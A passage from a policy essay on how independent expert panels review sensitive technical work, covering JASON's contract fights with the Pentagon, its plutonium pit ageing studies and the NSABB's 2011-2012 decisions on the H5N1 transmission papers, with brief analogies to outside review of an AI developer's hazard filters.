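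The delay in 2002 was short. On 10 May JASON signed a $3.3 million contract with the office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, which supervised DARPA, and kept the right to choose its own members. Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002) reports that about 15 studies were waiting and that the summer session would begin in mid-June as usual. The dispute still held up some counterterrorism work, only months after the September 2001 attacks.

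DARPA's complaint would apply more strongly to a review of an AI hazard boundary. JASON requires its members to hold a university post. This rule avoids a clear conflict of interest by excluding a developer's full-time employees, but it also excludes many of the people who could explain why a filter fails. A sponsor could get some of that knowledge by inviting company engineers to speak, without letting them help write the conclusions.

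### The cancellation of March 2019

In 2018 the Pentagon's research and engineering office still sponsored JASON. The five-year umbrella contract was due to expire on 31 March 2019. An official told Aftergood that in November 2018 the Pentagon began arranging another five-year contract with essentially the same structure. It invited bids and planned to announce the winner in mid-March.

On 28 March, three days before the old contract ran out, the Pentagon's contracting officer, Hilton, told MITRE that there would be no new contract (*Cancelation of Solicitation number HQ0034-19-R-0011*, 2019). The research and engineering office had expected to need several studies but now needed only one, so another umbrella contract "does not make economic sense at this time".

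Hilton offered MITRE a single study of electronic warfare, which includes jamming an enemy's radar and radio. The Jasons would probably do the work in the Washington area, not in La Jolla. The order that paid for JASON's management would end on 30 April, and the Pentagon would not replace it. The spring meeting could go ahead, although Hilton acknowledged that the decision would affect its agenda and purpose.

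The public found out at a hearing on 9 April. Jim Cooper, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for nuclear forces, asked Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), whether she knew that the Pentagon had "summarily terminated" the contract. Twelve days after the letter, she knew that the Pentagon had done something but apparently didn't know the details, and had asked her staff to find out more, even though NNSA, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, had several JASON studies planned or under way.

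Pentagon spokeswoman Heather Babb at first told reporters that the research and engineering office had "not terminated its contract" with MITRE. Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program* explains that this was true in a narrow sense, because the contract was about to expire and the Pentagon had no need to terminate it. Babb then confirmed that her office would have no contract with MITRE for JASON after 30 April.

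Other agencies also lost their usual way of ordering studies, because they had ordered them through the Pentagon's umbrella contract. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Cans JASON Even As Group Works Three Studies For NNSA* lists the studies that NNSA stood to lose, on the cybersecurity of operating equipment, the detection of nuclear explosions and the ageing of plutonium. NNSA wanted these studies and could pay for them.

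A person who knew the programme well told Defense One that JASON could not run on just one study. Its secure offices, security staff and meetings cost money before any study starts, and 10 to 15 studies a year normally cover these costs. MITRE understood the letter as an instruction to stop supporting JASON and said it was doing so.

An agency could avoid the problem by signing its own contract with MITRE, and NNSA did. By 25 April it had posted a notice that it would take over. Federal Compass' *Contract Award to MITRE Corporation for Program Management and Logistic Support* dates the award to 6 June, ten weeks after the Pentagon's letter and just before the summer session. The contract was initially worth $5 million and had grown to about $12 million when it ended in March 2021. An agency with a smaller budget, or with only one question, would have had much less reason to arrange its own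 contract.

Twenty-eight members of Congress wrote to Patrick Shanahan, the acting Secretary of Defense, on 3 May. Most were Democrats, but the signers included Chuck Fleischmann, a Republican whose district has a nuclear weapons plant (Leone, 2019, *Gang of Lawmakers Seeks Answers on JASON Transfer to NNSA*). They asked why the Pentagon had dropped JASON and whether the plutonium study would finish on time. They also wanted a permanent sponsor for the group, because NNSA had promised to fund it only until January 2020.

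The lawmakers suggested that NNSA or the Pentagon's acquisition and sustainment office, which buys and maintains weapons, might sponsor JASON, rather than insisting that the research and engineering office take it back. Aftergood (2019), in *Congress Members Speak Up for JASONs*, agreed that forcing an indifferent office to keep sponsoring the group would be pointless. This seems sensible, since a sponsor that doesn't want advice could still limit the group to dull questions.

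NNSA's help left JASON owing its survival to an agency whose warhead work it was reviewing. Levinson found in *Pentagon’s Advisory Group, JASON, Survives Another Competition* that from fiscal 2019 most of JASON's money came from the Department of Energy, to which NNSA belongs. This dependence is uncomfortable for a reviewer, even if the agency never takes advantage of it.

### Economy or dislike of advice

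Babb gave the Pentagon's fullest explanation in Defense News' *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract* (2019). The research and engineering office needed one study, she wrote, so ending the umbrella contract made "the most economic sense for the department". She added that the Pentagon remained committed to independent technical advice. It might still hire JASON for individual studies, but other contractors could also bid for them.

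JASON cost about $7 million a year, close to the $6.6 million average that Levinson calculated from contract records. In the same spring, the Pentagon asked Congress for $104 billion for research and engineering, about 15,000 times JASON's annual cost and $9 billion more than the year before.

Even that overstates the saving, because other agencies paid for their own studies. The Pentagon's own spending is hard to work out. Levinson's figures attribute all spending from 2014 to 2018 to the Pentagon, but this may be because other agencies sent their money through it, as they were expected to under the 2002 contract.

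A better version of the economy argument is that an office that needs one study a year has little reason to maintain a contract, a staff and secure rooms mainly for other departments. This could explain why the office wanted to stop being the sponsor, but not why officials invited bids for a contract covering many studies and withdrew the invitation at the last moment, or why they didn't first arrange for another agency to take over. A statement quoted by Gizmodo even referred to an intention "at high levels across the U.S. government" to extend the contract for a year.

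Aftergood saw the decision as part of a wider effort by federal agencies to limit independent scientific advice, and noted that the Navy had recently closed its own research advisory committee. In an NPR report that WAMC published, JASON's chair, Russell Hemley, stressed the group's independence and said its mix of talents often led it to very original solutions. Such independence could annoy a sponsor, which is a possible motive for the decision but doesn't show that anyone acted on it.

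Other observers doubted that JASON mattered so much. Loren DeJonge Schulman, a former Pentagon official, told Defense News that cutting off scientific expertise was a problem, but she wanted to know who had given JASON its tasks, whether the work had been useful and whether policymakers could understand it. A former intelligence official had come across only one JASON study in more than ten years, and thought its findings "didn't really represent reality". The official saw no sinister purpose in the cancellation.

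One anonymous reader's opinion of one study is weak evidence against JASON. Schulman's questions are harder to dismiss because the group's defenders could cite a few famous cases but not a full record of what its studies had achieved.

Nobody has publicly explained why the office's needs shrank from several studies to one between November and March. The office refused to answer reporters' questions, and the official who described the contract to Aftergood in detail did not know the reason. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) later attributed the break to Mike Griffin, the under secretary in charge of research and engineering, but that does not explain his motive. The lawmakers' letter and Aftergood's articles do not name any JASON report that might have provoked him.

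The offer of an electronic warfare study is weak evidence against the idea that Griffin's office wanted to silence the Jasons. Indifference fits the public facts at least as well as hostility does, but it is still dangerous to a group that depends on a single contract. An official who disliked a review of a hazard boundary could say that his office no longer needed the studies, without attacking the reviewers or disputing their findings.

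### What section 222 protects

Congress responded in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2020, the yearly law that sets defence policy, which President Trump signed on 20 December 2019. Section 222, *Advisory Role of JASON Scientific Advisory Group* (2019), orders the Secretary of Defense to "seek to engage" JASON's members as advisers "on an ongoing basis". It also moves responsibility for JASON from the research and engineering office to the acquisition and sustainment office, one of the options the 28 lawmakers had suggested.

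The words "shall seek to" require the Secretary only to try, so a Secretary who asked MITRE for terms and found them too expensive could argue that he had complied. Defense Daily reported that Congress gave a firmer instruction elsewhere in the same legislation, ordering NNSA to have JASON study the W87-1, a planned nuclear warhead, and assess the risks to certifying it and the need for planned upgrades. Such an order gives an agency much less room to avoid an awkward question. Congress could require a review of a particular hazard boundary in the same way.

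Under section 222, other federal bodies with national security responsibilities may ask JASON for studies, but each must pay the full cost of its study and a proportional share of overheads. Under a broader clause, the Secretary must seek to make the advisers available to any federal agency that asks. A health agency seeking review of a boundary around dangerous pathogens could probably qualify under either clause, since the subject is biological weapons.

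The law allows any suitable "arrangement", including a grant or a cooperative agreement, although the House had proposed a contract. In a note explaining the compromise, negotiators from the two chambers wrote that they expected one agreement to cover many studies and to be open to other agencies, like JASON's earlier contracts. The note makes Congress's intent clear, but the law itself does not require such an umbrella agreement.

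Before terminating the arrangement, the Secretary must notify the congressional defence committees, send them a report and then wait 180 days. The report must cover four years of JASON's projects and costs and give a timetable for closing the programme. It must also assess what the Pentagon would lose, where it could get comparable advice and what each alternative would cost. Schulman thought somebody should ask similar questions.

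The committees cannot veto the decision, but they gain time to change the law or find another sponsor. If the Pentagon had given such notice on 28 March 2019, the arrangement would have lasted until 24 September, after the summer session. But the Secretary may classify the report, so the public might not learn his reasons.

Section 222 has a larger gap in its wording. Its notice rule applies when the Secretary decides to "terminate" the arrangement, but the section does not mention expiry or a failure to renew. In 2019 the Pentagon let one contract expire and cancelled the search for the next, but insisted that it had terminated nothing. Congress could reply that letting the contract lapse amounts to termination, or that it breaks the continuing duty to seek JASON's advice. Both arguments are reasonable, but the Pentagon could again distinguish expiry from termination, as Babb did in 2019.

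The section describes JASON as an "independent, private" group but does not forbid a sponsor to demand a say in who belongs. A sponsor could therefore repeat DARPA's demand of 2001 and, if JASON refused, might argue that it had sought the group's advice in good faith. For a review of a hazard boundary, this is probably the most serious omission, because JASON differs from a government-appointed board mainly in its freedom to choose its own members.

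The section also sets no minimum number of studies and does not require an agency to publish any of them. But the Secretary must send the defence committees a yearly account of JASON's spending and studies by 1 March. A sharp drop in commissioned studies would appear in that account, so Congress could notice if an unwilling sponsor were slowly withdrawing work from the group.

### A year without a budget request

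The section had left out funding. For fiscal 2021, according to FAS, the Pentagon requested no money for JASON, although Congress had just told it to seek the group's advice on a continuing basis. The House added $3 million for overheads, and the defence authorization bill that Congress passed in December 2020 included the sum.

Section 222 had not clearly settled who should pay those overheads. Agencies must contribute in proportion to the studies they order, so their contributions cover little if few agencies order any. The Pentagon may pay some or all of the remainder, but only if the two sides specifically negotiate this. The law therefore protected JASON's right to receive orders better than it protected the offices and staff JASON needs to accept them.

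The $3 million was less than half of what JASON usually cost in a year. It was also only an authorization, which permits spending up to a set amount. Congress provides the money itself in appropriations acts. Still, the sum was meant for overheads, and agencies could be expected to pay separately for their own studies.

The Pentagon was slow to sign a new agreement as well. Section 222 gave it 120 days, until 18 April 2020, to seek one. In January 2020 NNSA extended its own deal for up to a year so that JASON could finish the existing studies while the Pentagon restored the old arrangement. Levinson reported that the Pentagon did not plan to invite bids for the new contract until about 13 December 2020, almost a year after the act became law. The act says the Pentagon "shall seek to" make an agreement, so it is hard to say whether this broke the deadline.

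### The contract since 2021

Only non-profit organisations and federally funded research centres could bid, and the winner needed a facility cleared for Top Secret work. MITRE won the contract in early 2021. Federal Compass' *Program Management and Logistic Support to the JASON Program* dates the award to 31 March, the day after NNSA's contract ended. If that is right, JASON moved from one contract to the next without a gap.

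In the award announcement, reproduced by Defense Daily, the Pentagon named the acquisition and sustainment office as the one MITRE would support, as section 222 required. By March 2026, according to HigherGov, the government had committed about $46 million, or 98 per cent of the contract's $47 million ceiling. That is roughly $9 million a year, compared with $6.6 million under the earlier contracts. Higher prices must explain some of the increase, but the increase is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's claim in 2019 that it needed only one study.

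The contract had now nearly reached its ceiling. On 10 March 2026 the Pentagon, which had begun to call itself the Department of War, posted a notice that it needed to raise the ceiling. GovContractFinder's copy of the notice, *Justification and Approval for Department of War's JASON Program* (2026), refers readers to an attachment for the reasons and does not give the new amount.

The $7.0 million order for JASON's management from the same month probably explains the increase. HigherGov puts the value of all orders on the contract at $52.3 million, about $5 million above the old ceiling. Without the new order, the total would be about $45 million, below the old ceiling.

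It is less clear which office now sponsors JASON. HigherGov attributes the March order to the research and engineering office, which dropped JASON in 2019. But the site also attributes the 2021 contract to that office, which contradicts the Pentagon's announcement. Either sponsorship has moved back to that office or the listing names the wrong one. This matters because section 222 deliberately gave sponsorship to a different office.

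The Pentagon began its search for JASON's next manager on 21 May 2026 and asked for replies by 4 June. According to HigherGov's copy of the notice, the manager would hold at least four meetings a year, arrange travel and handle the members' security paperwork. The Pentagon plans to consider only federally funded and university-affiliated research centres. MITRE runs several federally funded centres, so it may still be eligible.

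Such a notice only tests the market and does not commit the Pentagon to buy anything. But it is a better sign than the 2019 letter, because it treats JASON as a continuing programme and describes the new contract as a successor to MITRE's.

The Pentagon originally expected work under the current contract to finish on 30 September 2026. It moved the last date for new orders from 31 March to 27 August. Work already ordered can continue after that date, so the management order can run into 2027.

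It is still unclear whether the Pentagon has signed a successor contract since August. If it has not, JASON is in a milder version of its April 2019 position. Its management would have funding for six months after the last date for orders, compared with one month in 2019, but an agency with a new question would have no umbrella contract for ordering a study. Timing would again be a problem, because the management order ends just before the spring meeting at which the Jasons choose their studies. An agency that wanted a hazard boundary reviewed that summer would need the new contract in place by then, or would have to negotiate its own, as NNSA did.

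## JASON's reviews of ageing plutonium, 2006 to 2026

JASON's closest precedent for reviewing a hazard boundary is its three studies of ageing plutonium. NNSA and its laboratories estimate how long the plutonium in each American warhead will last. They keep most of the data and the results for particular weapons secret. NNSA also has a stake in these estimates, because a short lifetime strengthens its case for building factories. Congress wanted outsiders to check them, and JASON reported in 2006, 2019 and 2026.

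An AI developer has a similar stake in its own boundary, since its sales and reputation depend partly on where that boundary is set. Plutonium is easier to review, though, because it decays at the same rate regardless of what is published about it, while people trying to get past an AI filter can change their methods once they learn how it works.

### How a pit ages

A pit is the hollow plutonium core of a nuclear weapon. Explosives around it crush it and start a chain reaction. In most American weapons, this first stage, called the primary, has to set off a second, usually much larger stage. If the primary is too weak, the second stage fails.

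The United States has made few pits since 1989 and has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Because the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore cannot set off an old pit to find out whether it still works, they rely on records of past tests, experiments on plutonium and computer simulations.

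About one plutonium atom in 30,000 decays each year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report*. The atom emits a helium nucleus and becomes uranium, and the two fly apart and knock neighbouring atoms out of place. The loss of plutonium hardly matters, and weapon designers worried more that the damage would build up until the metal shifted into another crystal structure and cracked, or that the helium would collect in bubbles and weaken it. Some of the displaced atoms settle back into place, which repairs part of the damage.

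A pit's "minimum lifetime" is the age at which scientists can no longer vouch for the weapon, which is not necessarily the age at which the pit stops working. They estimate the margin, M, by which the primary's output exceeds what the second stage needs, and the total uncertainty in that estimate, U. The minimum lifetime, T, is the age at which M no longer exceeds U, or M(T) = U(T). If the margin shrinks by a known amount S each year and the uncertainty stays the same, then T = (M₀ − U₀) / S, where M₀ and U₀ are the values for a new pit.

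A pit's estimated lifetime depends heavily on the uncertainty, U. Suppose, hypothetically, that a new pit has a margin of 10 units and an uncertainty of 4, and loses 0.05 units of margin a year. Its lifetime is 120 years. If scientists are less sure how fast it ages, so that the uncertainty also grows by 0.05 units a year, the lifetime falls to 60 years, even though the metal is the same. An agency that neglects its research can therefore end up with a shorter official lifetime, which strengthens the argument for a factory.

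### The hundred-year finding of 2006

As late as May 2006, energy officials put the life of a pit at 45 to 60 years. In November, NNSA announced in *Studies Show Plutonium Degradation in U.S. Nuclear Weapons Will Not Affect Reliability* (2006) that the laboratories had concluded after five years of work that most pits in most weapons would last at least 85 years. Congress had required JASON to review that work, and JASON put the figure at 100 years or more for most pit types. For the remaining types, the laboratories had proposed remedies or begun to apply them.

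In *Pit Lifetime*, the public version of the review, Hemley, Meiron and colleagues (2007) explained that they had reached this view by assessing whether the laboratories' research was good enough to support a lifetime estimate, rather than by trying to produce a rival one. The report names all 13 of them, including Freeman Dyson.

JASON had unusually good access. The laboratories briefed it on pit lifetimes from July 2004 until at least June 2006, with separate sessions on the test records and the statistics. JASON wrote classified reports during this period, and the laboratories adjusted their research in response.

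The Jasons examined the records of underground tests, which had used pits of various ages. Instruments had measured some critical quantities to within 1 to 3 per cent, though accuracy varied by year. The Jasons concluded that the laboratories had learned all they could from these records, and found no sign of an ageing process that would harm the stockpile within a century.

No test had used a pit close to 100 years old, so the laboratories had also made artificially aged plutonium by mixing in plutonium-238, which decays much faster. This method is useful only if artificial ageing resembles natural ageing. The Jasons compared the two and found similar changes in density and strength. They also considered void swelling, which happens in nuclear reactors when radiation fills a metal with tiny holes and makes it expand. Nobody had observed it in the form of plutonium used in pits, and the Jasons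 gave a theoretical reason not to expect it.

The laboratories then simulated how such changes would affect the margin. Hemley and colleagues judged the framework scientifically valid, but noted that for a weapon with a small margin, different ways of handling errors give different lifetime estimates. They were also unhappy with the evidence on strength, because the laboratories had measured it slowly and under ordinary conditions, while a pit implodes almost instantly under enormous pressure. Someone who read only the laboratories' conclusions would probably have missed this weakness.

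The difference between 85 and 100 years is harder to explain. Hemley and colleagues recommended that the laboratories' own report give most weapon types a minimum of more than 100 years, but NNSA attributed the 85-year figure to the laboratories. Both figures can be true, because both are minimums. Still, outsiders cannot tell why the reviewers were more confident than the laboratory scientists who had done the work. NNSA did publish both figures, including the higher one, which gave less support to building new factories.

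There is no good evidence that JASON's review influenced Congress's decision to cancel the Modern Pit Facility. According to Arms Control Today, NNSA had proposed the plant to make 125 to 450 pits a year, and Congress cancelled it in 2006. Congress received the review only on 29 November, though news of longer pit lifetimes had leaked by the spring and may have had some influence.

The review had a clearer effect on the argument over the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a proposed new design. The American Physical Society told its members in 2007 that JASON's finding had put the need for that warhead in doubt. The Federation of American Scientists thought the finding should make a huge difference to production plans but probably would not. It believed the government mainly wanted to keep its weapon factories running permanently and was using old plutonium as an excuse.

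That prediction was roughly right, though it took some time to come true. The Obama administration postponed a plutonium building at Los Alamos for at least five years because the country did not need it yet. In 2018 NNSA adopted a new plan to make 80 pits a year, 30 at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant at Savannah River in South Carolina.

### The letter of 2019

A Senate committee then asked for another review. NNSA (2020) told the Senate that the request was too broad for JASON to complete in one summer. NNSA, JASON and the committee's staff had agreed to have JASON write a short letter about developments since 2006 and to consider a full study later.

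JASON's letter, dated 23 November 2019, is about three pages long. The Jasons saw no impending problem in the stockpile, but they warned that the laboratories' computer codes might not be valid for older pits. They also complained that the laboratories had given ageing research too little priority for a decade. They urged the government to restart pit manufacturing "as expeditiously as possible" while the research continued. They argued that rebuilding the factories and skills would take so long that, even in the best case, some pits would be 80 years old by then.

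An 80-year-old pit is close to the laboratories' minimum lifetime of 85 years but still 20 years below JASON's own figure of 100. The Jasons did not say in the public letter whether they still believed that figure.

NNSA had taken over JASON's contract in June, after the Pentagon dropped the group, and it wanted money to make 80 pits a year. A suspicious reader could conclude that JASON was returning a favor to the agency that had just saved it. The study's instructions add to that suspicion, because NNSA asked what prudent steps it could take "in addition to re-establishing a pit manufacturing capability", treating new production as already decided.

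Neither fact proves much. The committee had asked for the study before the Pentagon dropped JASON, and committee staff had agreed to the narrower task. NNSA had adopted its production plan in 2018, so a question that assumed new production only reflected existing policy. No public evidence shows that anyone at NNSA requested the endorsement or connected it with the contract.

The Jasons also had new data from experiments since 2006, which had detected changes in both naturally and artificially aged plutonium. GAO reports that in 2018 the Defense Programs Advisory Committee, a panel that advised NNSA's leaders, had made the same complaint about neglected research as the Jasons. That panel had its own ties to NNSA, but its complaint predated the contract dispute.

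JASON could also be critical of its sponsor. Spaulding and Asplund (2026) suggest in *The US government’s dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* that even JASON's word "expeditiously" could be a rebuke to Los Alamos. They argue that the laboratory had invested too little in the science of ageing and had not kept up its ability to make pits after Rocky Flats, the old factory in Colorado, closed in 1989.

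The innocent explanation therefore accounts well for JASON's criticism of the research, but less convincingly for its urgency about production. The Jasons admitted that the laboratories had presented their research programme only briefly, and that they would need more information for a detailed assessment. For the 2006 review, they had spent two years on the subject and had not recommended building anything. The new advice may still have been sensible, since a country that waits until its pits fail will have no time to build a factory. But JASON put its formal findings in a secret appendix, so the public could read the advice but not most of the reasons for it.

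NNSA made more use of the advice than of the cautions around it. Liang (2026), in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*, reports that the 2019 letter became part of the justification for NNSA's production plans. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which opposes the plans, says in *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* (2026) that the director of Los Alamos, Thom Mason, also cited the letter. Mason argued in 2021 that nobody could prove whether the old pits would work or fail, and that the solution was to start making new ones immediately.

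Congress also acted on the criticism of the research and ordered NNSA to write a ten-year plan for studying plutonium ageing. NNSA submitted it in September 2021, with an estimated cost of about $1 billion. Savannah River Site Watch's *NNSA Delays Urgent Research on Plutonium “Pit” Aging* (2024) reports that the group waited nearly three years for a copy and received it with 40 per cent blacked out.

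### What JASON found in 2026

In a spending act for fiscal 2024, Congress ordered the full study that JASON had not managed to do in 2019. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), the study's unclassified summary, is dated 25 March and has two pages of text.

The Jasons found that plutonium in the stockpile "appears to be aging slowly". They explained that until 2010, tests on plutonium as old as the stockpile had shown no deterioration that mattered to a weapon. After that, scientists began to see some effects of ageing. The first five years of research under NNSA's plan had shown gradual changes, but not enough to "call into question present weapons performance".

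This is reassuring about the present, but the future is less clear because the public summary contains no new figure to replace the 2006 figures of 85 or 100 years. JASON expected the laboratories to have updated assessments for each weapon by fiscal 2030.

Some of the best evidence may come after that. NNSA is building machines in Nevada for subcritical experiments, in which scientists crush plutonium with explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. JASON wanted NNSA to do these experiments there before fiscal 2030 if possible, and by 2035 at the latest. Senators noted in a December letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2025) that one of the main machines, Scorpius, had been delayed to 2033.

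JASON also asked for pit production capabilities that "may be needed to provide options" if ageing caused problems later. This supports being able to make pits, but with less urgency than in 2019. By 2026 the Pentagon again held JASON's main contract, so anyone who suspects that NNSA influenced the earlier letter could cite the softer wording as further evidence. But the Jasons had also seen five more years of results, which would be a good reason to sound less worried.

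Some statistical analyses of ageing use old data collected for other purposes, and JASON called these analyses "difficult, and risky". It told NNSA to document them thoroughly and have outsiders review them before basing important decisions on them. The same caution would suit a developer estimating the risk of a biological attack from a few old tests.

### Two blank pages

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of the pit programme, requested the summary under the Freedom of Information Act. NNSA sent it a copy with all the findings blacked out. The group published the result in July and pointed out in *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026) that the document was clearly marked as unclassified.

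Despite that marking, a separate notice on the summary's cover limited its distribution to NNSA and its contractors, on the ground that the summary concerned critical technology. Unclassified documents can carry such restrictions. NNSA gave a different reason for blacking out the text. The July copy of JASON's *Plutonium Aging* cites the Act's fifth exemption, which covers advice and internal discussion. The Department of Agriculture's lawyers had relied on a similar argument to withhold JASON's study of crop production.

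Dylan Spaulding, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, said the blank pages raised the question of whether NNSA was suppressing science that went against its programme. If the study supported the programme, he said, NNSA would surely want people to read it.

NNSA released the text on 7 August. Savannah River Site Watch (2026) attributed the release to records requests and a threatened lawsuit. The public could now compare the blank pages with the text that had been withheld, which is rarely possible with a redacted report. The summary contains no lifetime for any weapon, names no warhead and gives no measurements of plutonium, so it seems unlikely to help a foreign weapon designer. Its general conclusions resemble those that NNSA released in 2006 and 2020 without apparent harm.

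NNSA may have had a routine reason for the redaction, such as an official applying the exemption to all outside advice. The released text doesn't look like something an agency would need to hide, since it includes a recommendation NNSA likes. The redaction made a fairly mild document look damaging.

The delay also meant that people could not cite JASON by the deadline for public comments on an environmental study of pit production that NNSA was preparing. The comment period closed on 16 July, the day after the Union of Concerned Scientists announced the redaction. Savannah River Site Watch had asked for another 30 days and been refused. In August it submitted its comments on the JASON summary and argued that NNSA should accept them late. There is no evidence that NNSA timed the release to avoid comments.

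Liang notes that the full report is still withheld. Some of it probably should be, because details of how much a particular warhead's performance has declined would help an enemy.

### What each side takes from the summary

Opponents of the pit programme quote the findings. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026), Spaulding argued that ageing does not threaten the existing stockpile and that the new pits are really for new warheads. Jay Coghlan of Nuclear Watch New Mexico said the "plutonium aging excuse doesn't really hold water".

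Both have a good case against urgency. Spaulding and Asplund put the age of the pits in the stockpile at about 37 to 48 years. Even on the laboratories' lower estimate from 2006, most would not reach their minimum lifetime until the 2060s or later.

But some of the critics' claims go further than JASON's. Nuclear Watch New Mexico takes the new study to show little or no change since 2006, although JASON reported ageing effects first observed after 2010. JASON also limited its reassurance to present performance. The Los Alamos Study Group (2023), which also opposes pit production, had already objected to people who claimed to know that pits last "100 years or more". It thought ageing was not the main reason for the programme.

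Supporters of pit production rely on JASON's recommendation to continue it. *Once secret report on atomic weapons production released as greens fight plans* (Fretwell, 2026) noted that JASON gave this advice despite finding the existing pits adequate, and that NNSA and its critics interpreted the study differently. The argument for production is that it provides insurance. NNSA expects to finish the Savannah River plant between late 2031 and mid-2035, and its own staff doubt that schedule. If the laboratories discovered a serious problem with the pits in 2040, a country without a factory might need another decade or more to respond.

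This is a reasonable argument for having some capacity, but it does not establish how much. NNSA went further in its draft environmental study, claiming that many ageing pits would need replacing "in the coming years" to keep the stockpile reliable. Nothing in the public part of JASON's study supports that. Spaulding and Asplund are right that the study does not justify a requirement for 80 pits a year.

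JASON did not reject that number either, because its task was to review research on ageing. The required number also depends on how many warheads the country wants and whether it wants new designs, and the Jasons have no special authority on those questions. The senators' letter put the cost of the Savannah River plant at up to $25 billion, compared with at most $4.6 billion in NNSA's 2018 estimate. Congress could not judge from a better measurement of plutonium whether the insurance is worth that price.

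Much the same would happen with a hazard boundary. Suppose a cleared panel found that a model's answers about viruses currently gave little help to a weapon-maker, but recommended keeping the filter in case later models were more capable. The developer could accurately quote the recommendation, while its critics could accurately quote the finding. The panel could reduce the confusion by explaining how strict a filter its evidence supported, or by saying that it had not examined the question.

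### Access and the right to publish

Clearances gave the Jasons access for all three studies, but the time and material they had varied. For the 2006 study, they could follow the laboratories' work for two years and question the methods in detail. For the 2019 study, they had a summer and a brief presentation. Both reports carried JASON's name, and politicians and officials later cited them as if they had equal weight. A public summary of an AI review should therefore state what the reviewers saw and for how long. Disclosing this would seldom help anyone build a weapon.

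JASON was reasonably candid with NNSA, at least in public. It criticised the neglect of research in 2019 and risky statistics in 2026. Only cleared readers can judge whether it was equally candid in the classified reports. Unlike the 2006 report, the 2019 letter and the 2026 summary do not name their authors, so readers have one less way to check for conflicts of interest.

The Jasons could not control publication, because the sponsor owns the report. Although they wrote the 2026 summary without classified information, NNSA could still keep it from the public for more than four months. An AI company that owned a review of its own filter would not even face records requests. Before starting, the reviewers would have to get agreement on a fixed date for publishing the summary and a short list of acceptable reasons for deleting anything from it. The date should fall before the decision that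 the review is meant to inform, whether that decision concerns a factory or the release of a new model.

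## The US biosecurity board and the bird flu papers, 2011 to 2012

By the time the Jasons reviewed ageing plutonium, the government had long since decided which facts about it were too dangerous to publish. In 2011 a different group of outside experts, the US government's biosecurity board, faced that decision about a virus. Two research teams had found mutations that let bird flu spread through the air between mammals, and the government asked the board how much of the work the journals should print. The board answered in December and changed its answer in March 2012, when a third of its members disagreed with the others about one of the papers.

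The board's review of the bird flu papers resembles setting a hazard boundary more closely than the plutonium reviews do, because the useful and the dangerous biology came from the same experiments and the board had to find a line between them.

### Who sits on the board

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on dual-use research, which is research that could be used for good or harm. It was founded in 2004 (NSABB 2016). It is a statutory advisory committee, so officials choose its members, whereas the Jasons choose their own. Under the charter reproduced on NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, the Secretary of Health and Human Services appoints up to 25 voting members, for terms of up to four years, and names the chair. Members can include virologists, epidemiologists, lawyers, intelligence specialists and people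 from scientific publishing. Departments such as Defense and State send non-voting representatives.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, manages the board. An NIH employee calls every meeting, approves every agenda and must attend. NIH estimates that the board costs about $190,000 a year, including staff time, which is less than 3 per cent of what JASON cost in 2019. NIH also publishes a list of the board's members and their employers, while JASON publishes no such list.

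The board's charter has no rule on security clearances. The members heard a classified briefing in March 2012, so the government must have cleared those who attended, at least for the occasion. But they needed no clearance to read the bird flu papers, which were ordinary manuscripts from university laboratories. The government could not keep the papers secret as it does a warhead design, so it had to persuade scientists and editors to leave details out.

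### The first answer

Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands led one of the teams, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin led the other. NIH had funded both. In October 2011 the teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, according to NIH's *Meeting of the NSABB to Review Manuscripts on H5N1 Transmissibility Research* (2012).

The papers dealt with H5N1, a bird flu virus that is very dangerous to people who catch it. Nobody had known whether it could adapt to spread between mammals. Both teams reported mutations that allowed it to pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Health officials therefore had to take the threat of an H5N1 pandemic more seriously. They might also learn which mutations to watch for in wild viruses, but someone who wanted to cause a pandemic could use the same information.

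In December the board recommended that the journals publish the main finding but leave out details that would let someone misuse it. According to *The NSABB Recommendations* (2012), an article in *mBio*, the board had heard from influenza and public health experts and judged that the possible harm outweighed the benefits. The government endorsed this advice and sent it to the researchers and journals.

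The board also wanted a secure way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them. This was essential to the compromise, because a health official who knew only that dangerous mutations existed would not know which ones to look for.

The World Health Organization (WHO) held a technical meeting on the studies in February 2012. The authors presented unpublished data and clarified some points, then revised both papers after the meeting. According to emptywheel, a blog that was scornful of US policy, the American representative, Anthony Fauci, told the *New York Times* that there was a "very strong consensus" for getting the information to scientists. The United States was not part of that consensus.

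### Twelve votes to six

The board met again in private on 29 and 30 March. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records the votes. All 18 voting members recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. On Fouchier's, 12 voted to publish the data, methods and conclusions, and six voted against.

The board's second recommendation was that Fouchier's paper should be published, "but not as currently written". It wanted several scientific clarifications first. Elsewhere in the same document, the board wrote that the majority wanted the information in both papers communicated "in full". The two statements are consistent if the clarifications concerned wording and interpretation and removed no information, but readers have to infer this.

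The members disagreed more about how to apply the rule than about the rule itself. The board supported open publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to cause serious harm in the near future, or the risk was so great that no benefit could justify it. It also warned that Fouchier's paper should not include additional information that would let someone build a highly dangerous virus able to spread through the air between mammals.

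The twelve thought the paper did not contain such information because, as they read the data, the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that both spread through the air and was as dangerous as the original strain. The six concluded from the same data that the altered virus did spread through the air and seemed to be just as dangerous. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because his team had worked with less virulent strains.

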